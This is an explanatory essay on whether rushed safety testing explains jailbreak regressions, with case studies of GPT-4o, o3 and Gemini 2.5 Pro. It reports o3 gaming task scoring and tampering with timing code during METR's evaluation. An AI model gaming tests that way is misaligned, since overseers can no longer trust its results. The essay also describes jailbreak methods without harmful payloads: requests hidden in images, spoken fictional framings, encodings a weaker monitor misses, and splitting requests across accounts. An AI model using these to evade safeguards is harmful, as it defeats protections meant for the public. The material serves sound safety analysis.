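# Does shortened safety testing before release explain jailbreak regressions found after launch?

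## What does it mean to say that rushed testing caused a jailbreak regression?

A jailbreak is an input crafted to make an AI model give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers look for jailbreaks before release by red-teaming, which means having people or programs attack the model to find flaws. They publish some of the results in a system card (or model card), a report on the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Outsiders look for jailbreaks too, and often post some within days of a launch.

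The same attacks have succeeded more often against some new models than against their predecessors, which is called a jailbreak regression. A common explanation is that the developer was in a hurry and cut its safety testing. News reports described such cuts for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024 and its o3 in 2025, and critics suspected one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This explanation combines several claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

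### The layers of protection

Developers put several safeguards around a chat model, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the next. This is usually called defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers adopting it across training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring.

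The innermost layer is refusal training. A language model that has only learned from text has broad abilities but hasn't learned to refuse requests. Developers train it further on examples of good refusals and on ratings of its answers by people or other AI systems. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Jailbreaks exploit the capabilities that remain. A model that refuses a blunt request may answer it when the user rewords it, splits it into steps or puts it in a different context. Developers can train against each new trick, but too much of this training causes over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests, such as medical questions, because they resemble harmful ones.

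The model is surrounded by filters, usually smaller AI systems called classifiers, which check the user's message, the model's answer or both, and block what looks dangerous. In a recent Anthropic design, a probe that needs very little compute reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) on all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. An attacker therefore needs wording that both works on the model and gets past the filters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of the government body's tests, raises the possibility of using a language or encoding that the main model understands and a weaker monitor does not. Developers can respond by blocking some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this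 a safety margin and describes the margin for Claude Fable 5 as much larger than in any earlier launch.

The outermost layer monitors accounts over time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), accounts that cross a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and OpenAI can restrict or ban them. This layer stays active after a jailbreak, so an attacker who gets an answer may still lose the account. Losing access matters because OpenAI expects someone working towards a biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Attackers can try to stay under the threshold by spreading their requests over several accounts.

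So a screenshot of a forbidden answer doesn't show how much protection the attacker had to get past. Published scores can have the same problem. OpenAI ran the general jailbreak test in that system card on the model without its full production safeguards, so the result covers only one layer of protection.

### Jailbreaks, regressions and faults in testing

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof, and test results so far give little reason to disagree. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its trends report, meaning one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. A jailbreak found after launch doesn't by itself show that testing failed, because by that standard testing would have failed for all of those systems.

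The effort needed to jailbreak a system is more informative than whether it can be jailbroken. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. The earlier one was jailbroken in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later one took more than 7 hours of expert work and a newly invented attack. Both count as jailbroken, but the later one took roughly forty times as long to break.

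Claude Fable 5 was jailbroken soon after launch, but this did not show a regression, which would mean that it was easier to jailbreak than the model before it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government put export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and says Fable 5 launched with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Anthropic is describing its own product, though it reports that government testers also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

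What the attacker asks for also matters. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK institute, Davies (2025) described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer can therefore publish accurate and impressive figures for the heavily defended category in the same week that users post toxic output from the same model.

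A jailbreak regression means that a new model is easier to jailbreak than the old one. Showing this requires running the same attacks on both models, with the same settings, and judging the answers by the same rule. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how this rate can mislead. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a one-try rate for the old model cannot be compared with a best-of-many rate for the new one. Judges also make errors. In the paper's worked example, two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time score 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge makes different mistakes on each.

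Testing is at fault if the developer skipped a test it should have run, or ran it badly. Regressions can happen without such a fault. OpenAI reports that the share of unsafe answers to its severe biology prompts rose from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. Between the same two models, the share of harmless biology requests wrongly refused fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. The severe prompts came from synthetic data and ordinary use as well as red-teaming, so the unsafe-answer rate is only a loose measure of jailbreaks. Still, OpenAI found what it calls a slight safety regression in its own evaluation, then released the model with other safeguards around it.

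### Capability evaluations and safeguard testing

"Safety testing" covers two activities, and a developer can cut one without cutting the other. A capability evaluation measures what dangerous things a model can do. Safeguard testing measures how well the refusals, filters and monitors withstand attempts to bypass them. In the scheme the Frontier Model Forum describes, developers evaluate capabilities first. If the model crosses a danger threshold, they add safeguards and test whether those work.

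Evaluators who measure a model's capabilities usually don't want it to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many biosafety evaluations take place before the developer has put mitigations in place. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the biological content filters off and also had a "railfree" version of the model. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5 to measure how well it could run an influence campaign, a task that the fully trained model refused. Evaluations like these are not designed to find jailbreaks, because they leave out many of the safeguards that a jailbreak has to overcome. A developer could therefore shorten them from a month to a week with little effect on its chances of finding a jailbreak.

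Rushed testing can also cause a regression indirectly. If a hurried capability evaluation wrongly places a model below the danger threshold, the developer may never build the stronger safeguards.

Calendar time is also a poor measure of testing effort. The testing window is the time between testers receiving a near-final model and its public release, while testing effort is the total tester-hours and computing used to look for flaws. For GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organisations had a window of a little over a month, starting on June 3, 2026. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Since 10,000 GPUs of the type used in that count could do this work in about three days, a short window can include a lot of automated testing.

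### Four links

With these distinctions in place, the claim that rushed testing caused a regression comes apart into four links. All of them have to hold.

1. The cut: the developer shortened the window or reduced the effort for the tests that bear on jailbreaks.
2. Presence: the flaw was already there in the version, and in the channel (text, images, voice), that the testers were working on.
3. Discovery: with more time, testers would probably have found it.
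4. Response: once they had found it, the developer would have fixed it or delayed the launch.

Public debate mostly concerns the cut in testing, which is the easiest link to document. But the explanation requires all four links to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each link has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole explanation has about a 24% chance of being true (0.7⁴).

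Training and design decisions create weaknesses, and testing gives the developer a chance to remove them. So even when all four links hold, rushed testing explains only why a weakness survived to launch, not why the new model had it when the old one did not.

### An invented case

Suppose a company replaces its chat model, Wren 1, with Wren 2, and cuts red-teaming from five weeks to one. Ten days after launch, a user posts a jailbreak that writes the forbidden request as a line in a court transcript and asks the model to continue the testimony. Researchers try it on both models with the same 200 requests, one attempt each, and the same judge scoring the answers. Wren 1 gives 20 harmful answers and Wren 2 gives 60. This shows a regression after testing was shortened, but we would need more details to tell whether the shorter testing caused it.

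Suppose the trick works only when the user speaks it aloud, and the company gave testers a text-only model, then switched on voice at launch. The weakness was not present in what they tested, so four more weeks of typing would have found nothing. The same is true if the weakness came from a change to the model after testing. Testers usually work on a checkpoint, a saved version from some point in development, and the company may have trained Wren 2 further after they finished. A model's name does little to identify the version tested. In August 2026, OpenAI had July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in use at the same time, in different products. But if the company withheld voice from its testers because the schedule left no room for it, then hurry is part of the explanation, since it reduced what they tested.

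Suppose instead that the trick worked on the tested version but was very hard to find. Suppose also that the red-teamers make 2,000 attempts a week, each with a small, independent chance *p* of finding it. The chance that *n* attempts find it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per attempt | Found in one week | Found in five weeks | Found in a million public attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 98% | over 99.9% | practically certain |
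| 1 in 5,000 | 33% | 86% | practically certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 10% | practically certain |

The shorter window makes a large difference only in the middle row. Testers find common flaws even in the shorter window, and the rarest ones are mostly found by users after release. The numbers are only an illustration, because real testers build on what nearly worked and so do better than random draws. But more people do attempt jailbreaks after release, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* assumes both this and that new ways around the safeguards will emerge during deployment. Some attacks do not exist yet on launch day, which is one reason the institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers keep reassessing safeguards after release.

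If the transcript trick was already known from Wren 1, the company could have replayed it automatically. Running every previously found jailbreak against a new model before release is called regression testing, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists it among the checks on that model. Replaying 200 stored prompts fits easily into a one-week testing window, so if the company failed to do it, the short schedule could hardly explain that fault in its testing.

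The response link can break in two ways. Testers may have reported the transcript answers in their first few days, and managers may have decided that most were acceptable under a new policy of refusing less. Or everyone may have agreed that the answers were harmful, but the company launched on the planned date anyway because it trusted its filters to catch the worst of them. In both cases the testers found the flaw within their single week, so a longer search would not have changed the outcome. A longer window might still have helped if the company had used it for repairs, since engineers may need three weeks to fix a flaw that testers find in three days.

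## How much was safety testing shortened, and which tests were cut?

Journalists, relying mostly on anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI cut testing time for GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI partly confirmed the GPT-4o account. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, journalists documented a late safety report, not shortened testing. The OpenAI tests that news reports identify as shortened were mainly capability evaluations, which are not designed to find jailbreaks.

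### GPT-4o: one week for the catastrophic-risk tests

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon. That summer, The Washington Post reported (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) that testers had compressed these evaluations into a single week to meet the leadership's launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The Post's sources were three people familiar with the matter who feared retaliation if named, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

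A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed the one-week schedule and conceded that the timing had been "squeezed", but said it was enough to complete the tests. He said the team had done dry runs for a few weeks beforehand and scheduled human evaluators in different cities so that they could start as soon as the model arrived. This cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had also agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

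The fallback counts in OpenAI's favour, because a bad result would not have forced it to choose between safety and its launch date. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, that the board would have limited time to analyse them. Even when testers finish every test, reviewers may have too little time to understand the results.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allocate more time in future. OpenAI had made much the same promise before the Post's article appeared, writing in *OpenAI safety update* (2024), eight days after the launch, that it needed to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". Both sides therefore agree that the week was tight but disagree about whether it was enough.

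OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes tests in four categories under the Preparedness Framework: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and autonomy. For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the model 172 hacking challenges. For biology, it had experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a research version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. Another month of these tests would probably have revealed few jailbreaks.

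OpenAI also writes that it ran these evaluations throughout training, with "a final sweep" before launch. The week in the Post's article was probably that final sweep, though OpenAI doesn't make the connection. If so, the week was the end of a longer process, but it was also when testers had the version closest to release.

Red-teaming ran separately and for much longer. More than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI asked them to look for new risks and to stress-test the safeguards as it developed them, which is work that can find jailbreaks. They went through four phases:

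1. Ten people tried early checkpoints in single exchanges, using text and audio.
2. Thirty people worked on checkpoints with early safeguards, and could now also send images.
3. Sixty-five people tested later checkpoints and release candidates, with improved safeguards, in longer conversations.
4. Sixty-five people tested the final candidates in real time through the voice mode of the iPhone app.

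The red-teaming therefore began about ten weeks before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. The later work makes sense because OpenAI released only text output in May and held voice back. OpenAI counted more than 70 outside experts in its May update and more than 100 in its August system card, so many of them may have joined after the text launch.

This makes it hard to blame the compressed week for any jailbreak in GPT-4o. None of the people in the Post's article describes a cut in red-teaming. But OpenAI doesn't date the four phases, and it concentrated the red-teaming on voice, which was not yet released. It covers text and images only in a footnote, where it writes that it evaluated them, updated safeguards and found no risks beyond those it had described for GPT-4. It is not known how many hours anyone spent before May 13 trying to jailbreak the text version, which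 the public got first.

Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, began testing GPT-4o only after the text launch. METR is a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, and Apollo Research tests models for deception. Their tests, too, measured capabilities. METR found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4, which fits OpenAI's own rating of low risk in that category. This is some evidence that the shortened evaluations did not lead OpenAI to underrate GPT-4o and give it weak safeguards, though METR did not check the biological rating.

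### o3: days where GPT-4 had months

The Financial Times published its report on April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. GPT-4's testers had six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* takes the word "reckless" from a current tester, who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

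Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that GPT-4's testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. A one-week window would have missed anything that takes that long to find. But GPT-4's testers had to work out how to test that kind of model, and later testers could reuse their methods, so the same discovery might take less time on a later model. This discovery, too, was about capabilities, so it is weak evidence of how long testers need to find jailbreaks.

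The newspaper's sources also said that OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. In these tests, OpenAI trains a model further on custom data to see how much it could help with, say, a biological weapon. The sources also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then continued developing the model, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

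OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation weakens the comparison with GPT-4 because it lets testers do more in a day. But the sources described fewer resources as well as fewer days, and it is unclear from OpenAI's reply whether the total effort fell. According to Investing.com's summary, the sources also said that OpenAI spent less time mitigating risks. If that is right, the schedule could have hurt OpenAI's ability to fix problems as well as find them.

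OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that METR's evaluation lasted 15 days and used earlier checkpoints of both models. City AM described some testing windows as "less than a week", which could also be true if different groups had different amounts of time. OpenAI doesn't give the length of Apollo Research's tests for deception and scheming or Pattern Labs' tests of hacking skills.

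Fifteen days were enough for METR to catch o3 cheating because the model did it often. It tried to game the scoring in roughly 1% of all task attempts, and in one environment it successfully tampered with the timing code in 5 of 24 experiments. According to OpenAI's summary, METR had reservations about more than the number of days. It thought that evaluating a model's capabilities only after training has finished gives limited assurance, and that testing during development might also be needed.

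The system card also shows what happened to the tests that bear on jailbreaks:

- OpenAI replayed jailbreaks that human red-teamers had written. o3 avoided an unsafe answer practically every time, and its predecessor o1 did so 97% of the time. On StrongReject, an academic set of common attacks, both scored 97%.
- Outside red-teamers sent pictures and text to anonymised versions of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini side by side and picked the least safe answer. They generally judged o3 and o4-mini safer than o1. They had several near-final checkpoints over the course of the work.
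- The UK AI Security Institute received what OpenAI calls "an early version of the safeguards", along with the models for capability tests.

OpenAI kept jailbreak testing for o3, and its replay of known attacks showed no regression from o1. However, a government institute tested an early version of the safeguards, so its results can't confirm that the released version works. OpenAI doesn't state how much the two versions differed or how long the institute had to test.

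There is good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing of o3, since eight people's accounts are harder to dismiss than one disgruntled employee's. There is much less evidence that OpenAI spent less time looking for jailbreaks.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a late report

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, without a model card. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) contrast this with public promises Google made to the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The White House promise explicitly covered the results of adversarial testing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

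Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought the delay and the missing red-teaming results suggested that Google had not finished its safety testing before the release, and perhaps still hadn't. He said Google might instead have finished and be holding its results until the model was available to all users. Google denied breaking its commitments. It planned to publish one detailed technical report for the whole model family with the final version, and it published a longer report in late June.

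The dispute resumed in August, when the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter, signed by 60 UK lawmakers, that accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust". Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports the company's reply that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This was more than the company had been willing to say in April, but it still did not say when those testers got the model or how long they had it.

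None of this establishes that testing was shortened. A company may publish no results because it hasn't finished its tests, or because it has finished them but publishes only at general release. Late and thin reports were also common at the time. OpenAI had published its card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product, it released GPT-4.1 with no safety report, and critics found Meta's card for Llama 4 just as thin. The missing card is a reason to trust Google's account less, but it is only weak evidence that its testing was short.

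The May 9 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists red-teaming by specialist teams and by automated systems among its methods. However, the scores it publishes come from automated safety evaluations and exclude human red-teaming. It also omits the outside testers' findings on weapons. The card compares the March model with Gemini 1.5 Pro and reports that the rate of rule violations in text was 7 percentage points lower. Gemini 2.0 came out between the two, so these scores cannot show whether the March model was better or worse than its immediate predecessor.

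Google deliberately left out some tests, according to the card. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, it tests for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, so a new version doesn't automatically get the full set. To allow for this, Google sets alarm levels well below the danger levels. When it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro on May 6, it repeated only part of the cybersecurity evaluations, because the March version had reached an alarm level in that area. Its assurance evaluators, who work outside the development team, assessed the update only for child safety. Google also reran the automated safety evaluations. The May version therefore received fewer new tests than the March one. This followed Google's policy, and the card shows no sign of a rush to meet a release date.

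The lawmakers asked Google to name its outside testers for every release and give exact testing timelines. That information would show whether Google had shortened the testing period.

### How long is long enough?

The nearest thing to an official standard is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The drafters discussed removing the requirement for independent external evaluation but kept it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who sign must also submit a safety report before release, according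 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so a delay like Gemini's would now cause problems with the regulator as well as the press.

The standard is soft. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "appropriate" in its glossary as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice or by something more advanced. "Best practice" depends on which methods AI developers accept as the best. All three disputed launches came before the Code, so none of them broke it. The 20-day minimum applies to model evaluations in general, and no comparable minimum exists specifically for jailbreak testing.

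| Model and release | Who tested | Time before release | What they tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers for OpenAI | Up to six months | Safety, including dangerous capabilities | Windows Central, from the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Catastrophic-risk capabilities | The Washington Post, in the Sun Journal |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About ten weeks before the text launch, then six more | New risks and safeguards, mostly for voice | OpenAI |
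| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days of testing | Autonomous capabilities | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | Outside evaluation | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Outside evaluation | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private red-teaming organisations | A little over a month | Safeguards | OpenAI's system card |

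GPT-4o's compressed week of testing was a quarter of the time the EU's Code recommends, and METR's 15 days with o3, which included 10 or 11 business days, were about half. Anthropic gave outside evaluators even less time than METR had, and it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the Code was published. So short testing windows were not limited to the companies covered in the newspapers. If a short window were enough to cause a jailbreak regression, the Claude models should have had one too.

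According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less can try basic prompts and standard red-teaming methods, which tend to reveal only the obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build special tools or repeat runs that failed. A developer can make up for part of this by giving them deeper access. Evaluators who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, for example, need fewer samples for a reliable result. The paper is mainly about capability evaluations, and it assumes that a longer window means more expert hours, which may not be true if the same few people are testing several models at once.

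One drawback of allowing 20 business days for testing is that the developer may keep changing the model, so that evaluators thoroughly test a version that nobody will use. A company can avoid this by freezing the model for a month, which costs it a month of sales, or by giving testers new checkpoints as it makes them, as OpenAI did with o3's red-teamers.

Schedules can also limit the advice a developer takes. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it asked METR to review its method for estimating what a malicious user could train the model to do. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR still made 17 recommendations. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company changed its procedure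 in response and recorded its reasons when it declined a recommendation.

Most published access times are for outside assessments of capability, while the length of safeguard testing is often not reported. According to the same OpenAI document, the company also reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. Some evaluators told the Financial Times anonymously that their access was too short, but a signed report saying so would need OpenAI's approval.

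There is little evidence about testing periods in 2026, and the best-documented case contradicts the idea that they only get shorter. GPT-5.6's red-teamers spent roughly 25 business days testing its safeguards, more than the EU's figure. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page shows that Apollo assessed the same model for deception, scheming and sabotage, using pre-release checkpoints for comparison. One launch doesn't establish a trend, especially since companies with longer testing periods have more reason to publish them.

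## What was found in GPT-4o after launch, and was it in a part that had been tested?

In the weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, researchers found that it resisted most typed jailbreaks better than GPT-4V, an earlier version of GPT-4 that accepts images. But attacks that used images succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-4V. OpenAI's red-teamers could send images, so they were able to test the part of the model with this weakness. Two research teams also reported jailbreaks through voice, but they used an older voice system because OpenAI had not yet released the new one.

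These findings help to test a rival to the rushed-testing explanation, which is that new models add channels, such as speech, that give attackers something new to try. OpenAI built GPT-4o to handle text, images and sound together, but the release dates make it a weaker example of this than its design suggests.

### What users could reach, and when

According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), the company trained a single neural network on text, images and sound, but on May 13 it released only text and image input, with text output. ChatGPT users could still talk to GPT-4o from the first day, through a feature OpenAI had already built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Willison (2024) explained in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* that a separate model, Whisper, turned the user's speech into text, GPT-4o answered in text, and a third model read the answer aloud. Many users mistook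 this for the new voice mode, and three days after the launch OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app that the new mode was still to come.

OpenAI had planned a small trial of the new voice mode for late June but delayed it by a month, partly for safety. In a statement reproduced by 9to5Google (2024), the company said it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content" and preparing its infrastructure for millions of users. Axios (2024) reported that the trial began at the end of July with a small number of paying subscribers. OpenAI released GPT-4o's own image generator on March 25, 2025, more than ten months after announcing it.

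OpenAI compressed its catastrophic-risk tests into one week, but it also held back GPT-4o's voice feature for about eleven weeks after the text launch. Its spokesperson told The Washington Post, in the article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the company had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

### Typed attacks and attacks through images

In *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4V through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. They first asked 2,000 harmful questions without any jailbreak. They then applied several published attack methods to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. For images, they used two public collections from 2023, with 2,180 queries in total. The first puts the harmful request in a picture of text, and the second pairs it with a generated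 picture of the subject.

Typed attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4V for every method and every way of judging the answers, except for a method that rewords requests persuasively, which succeeded about 62% of the time on both models. Six well-known jailbreak templates from the internet never worked on either model. Ying and colleagues suspect that OpenAI blocks such templates by recognising their patterns.

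On images, GPT-4o did worse. The table below averages the paper's results across topics, counting each equally. For the second image collection, it leaves out five topics, such as legal and financial advice, where both models answered most requests and the questions were often not very harmful.

| How the researchers asked | GPT-4V: harmful answers | GPT-4o: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful questions, typed | 4.7% | 9.3% |
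| First image collection, questions typed instead | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| First image collection, questions in images | 7.8% | 24.0% |
| Second image collection, questions typed instead | 20.4% | 24.3% |
| Second image collection, questions with images | 8.0% | 19.7% |

GPT-4V was much less likely to answer a request in an image than the same request typed. Ying and colleagues think OpenAI had added defences against these particular attacks. GPT-4o showed much less of this extra caution, and on the first collection it was more likely to answer the image version. For fraud, the image attack's success rate rose from 8% on GPT-4V to 48% on GPT-4o.

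The same image attack worked about three times as often on the newer model, which is the comparison that matters for a regression. Ying and colleagues call the image attacks "largely ineffective" against both models because typing the question often worked at least as well, but that matters to an attacker choosing a method.

The result for plain typed questions is less secure because it depends on which judge scores the answers. The researchers used four automatic judges and relied mainly on GPT-4o, which saw both the question and the answer. A ChatGPT judge that saw only the answer reversed the result, with average rates of 33% for GPT-4V and 15% for GPT-4o. There is good reason to discount that judge, which sometimes counted a bare apology as a successful jailbreak, but GPT-4o was itself one of the two models under test. On the first image collection, all four judges rated GPT-4o worse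 on average, so that result doesn't depend on which judge is used.

It is also uncertain how much of the change came with GPT-4o itself, because some of the extra caution about images could have disappeared earlier. The GPT-4V in the study was a preview version, while OpenAI's launch post compares GPT-4o with the later GPT-4 Turbo.

### The voice studies tested the older system

In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) played computer-generated speech from a laptop to a phone running the ChatGPT app. They asked 30 forbidden questions on six topics, including fraud and physical harm. They held about 1,000 conversations over ten days and judged the answers by hand.

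The app answered 7 of the 30 questions when they were asked plainly. The researchers then read out five text jailbreaks that had worked well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but these succeeded in only 5 of 150 attempts. They took almost three minutes on average to speak, which was too long for conversation, and the app often began answering at a pause before it had heard the question. It also refused most of them even when the attached question was simple arithmetic, which suggests that OpenAI had a filter for known jailbreaks. The researchers then wrote three short fictional framings, which took about eight seconds to speak and succeeded in 70 of 90 attempts.

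Ying and colleagues ran a smaller voice test with 40 questions. Their persuasive rewordings of the questions succeeded 35 times out of 40 when typed and 32 times when spoken. Attacks that rely on strings of odd symbols all failed in speech, because the symbols are lost when read aloud.

Both teams used the public app in May and June, when Whisper was still transcribing everything the user said. GPT-4o therefore received only text, so the fictional framings probably exposed a weakness in how the model handled text rather than in voice, which both teams present as a new attack surface. As expected with transcription, typed and spoken jailbreaks had closely matching success rates in Ying and colleagues' test.

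The voice results can't show a regression either, because Shen and colleagues didn't try their framings on GPT-4 or type them into GPT-4o, and Ying and colleagues didn't compare GPT-4o with GPT-4V on voice. The high success rate is evidence that GPT-4o was easy to jailbreak with a good story, but GPT-4 might have been just as easy.

### Why refusals learned on text may fail elsewhere

The new-channel explanation could still be right about other models, because refusals could plausibly fail on unfamiliar kinds of input. If nearly all refusal training examples are typed, the model learns to refuse when typed words produce certain internal activations. A photograph of the same words enters through a different route and can produce different activations. The model may then understand the request well enough to answer it without refusing.

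Filters can have the same gap. If a filter checks only typed text, an attacker can put the harmful part of a message in a picture and type something innocent beside it.

A more capable model can make this worse even if its refusals stay the same. An attack that hides a request in a picture works only if the model can read the picture, and OpenAI described GPT-4o as especially good at vision. Ying and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's stronger ability to combine images and text may have contributed to the image results, but they didn't test this separately from weaker refusals, so the cause is uncertain.

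The older voice system mostly avoided the problem because it converted speech to text, the kind of input on which OpenAI had trained refusals. The new voice mode takes in sound directly. OpenAI checked whether refusals carried over by using a speech generator to read its existing text safety tests to the model. The model avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time in text and practically every time in audio. As a second safeguard, OpenAI ran its existing text filter over conversation transcripts.

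This is good evidence that refusals can carry over between channels. But it comes from OpenAI's standard safety tests converted to speech, and determined attacks could give a different result. OpenAI also acknowledges that the generated speech may not capture tone of voice, background noise or several people talking at once. In other testing, it saw anecdotal signs that poor sound quality, echoes and interruptions made the model less safe. It was still developing fixes for such problems when it published the system card in August.

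### What could a longer test in May have caught?

Red-teamers could have found the image weakness before launch. They had versions of GPT-4o that accepted images, and both image collections had been public since the previous year. If each query took ten seconds, running all 2,180 one at a time would take about six hours, so a team with one week could have run the whole set many times.

OpenAI's system card doesn't give success rates for attacks through images, and OpenAI reports only that it found no risks from text and images beyond those it had described for GPT-4 and GPT-4V. Perhaps nobody ran these collections. Perhaps OpenAI ran them on a version with stronger safeguards than the one Ying and colleagues reached through the API. Or perhaps it saw the higher rates and didn't count them as a new risk, because GPT-4V had the same kind of weakness. A longer testing window might have helped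 in the first case, if nobody ran them because of the schedule, but it would have made little difference in the other two.

Testers could also have run a stored set of questions on both models and found that GPT-4o answered plain harmful questions more readily. If that change was real, OpenAI may have intended some of it as part of making the model refuse less.

Red-teamers could probably have found the fictional framings before launch too. The app turned speech into text, so they could have typed the framings into any late checkpoint without using the voice feature. More time on text could have helped, because OpenAI had concentrated its red-teaming on voice.

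A longer test in May would have made little difference to the new voice mode, because OpenAI kept testing it after the text launch and released it later. OpenAI's own testing found the weaknesses with noise and interruptions, so they are not evidence that testers ran out of time to look.

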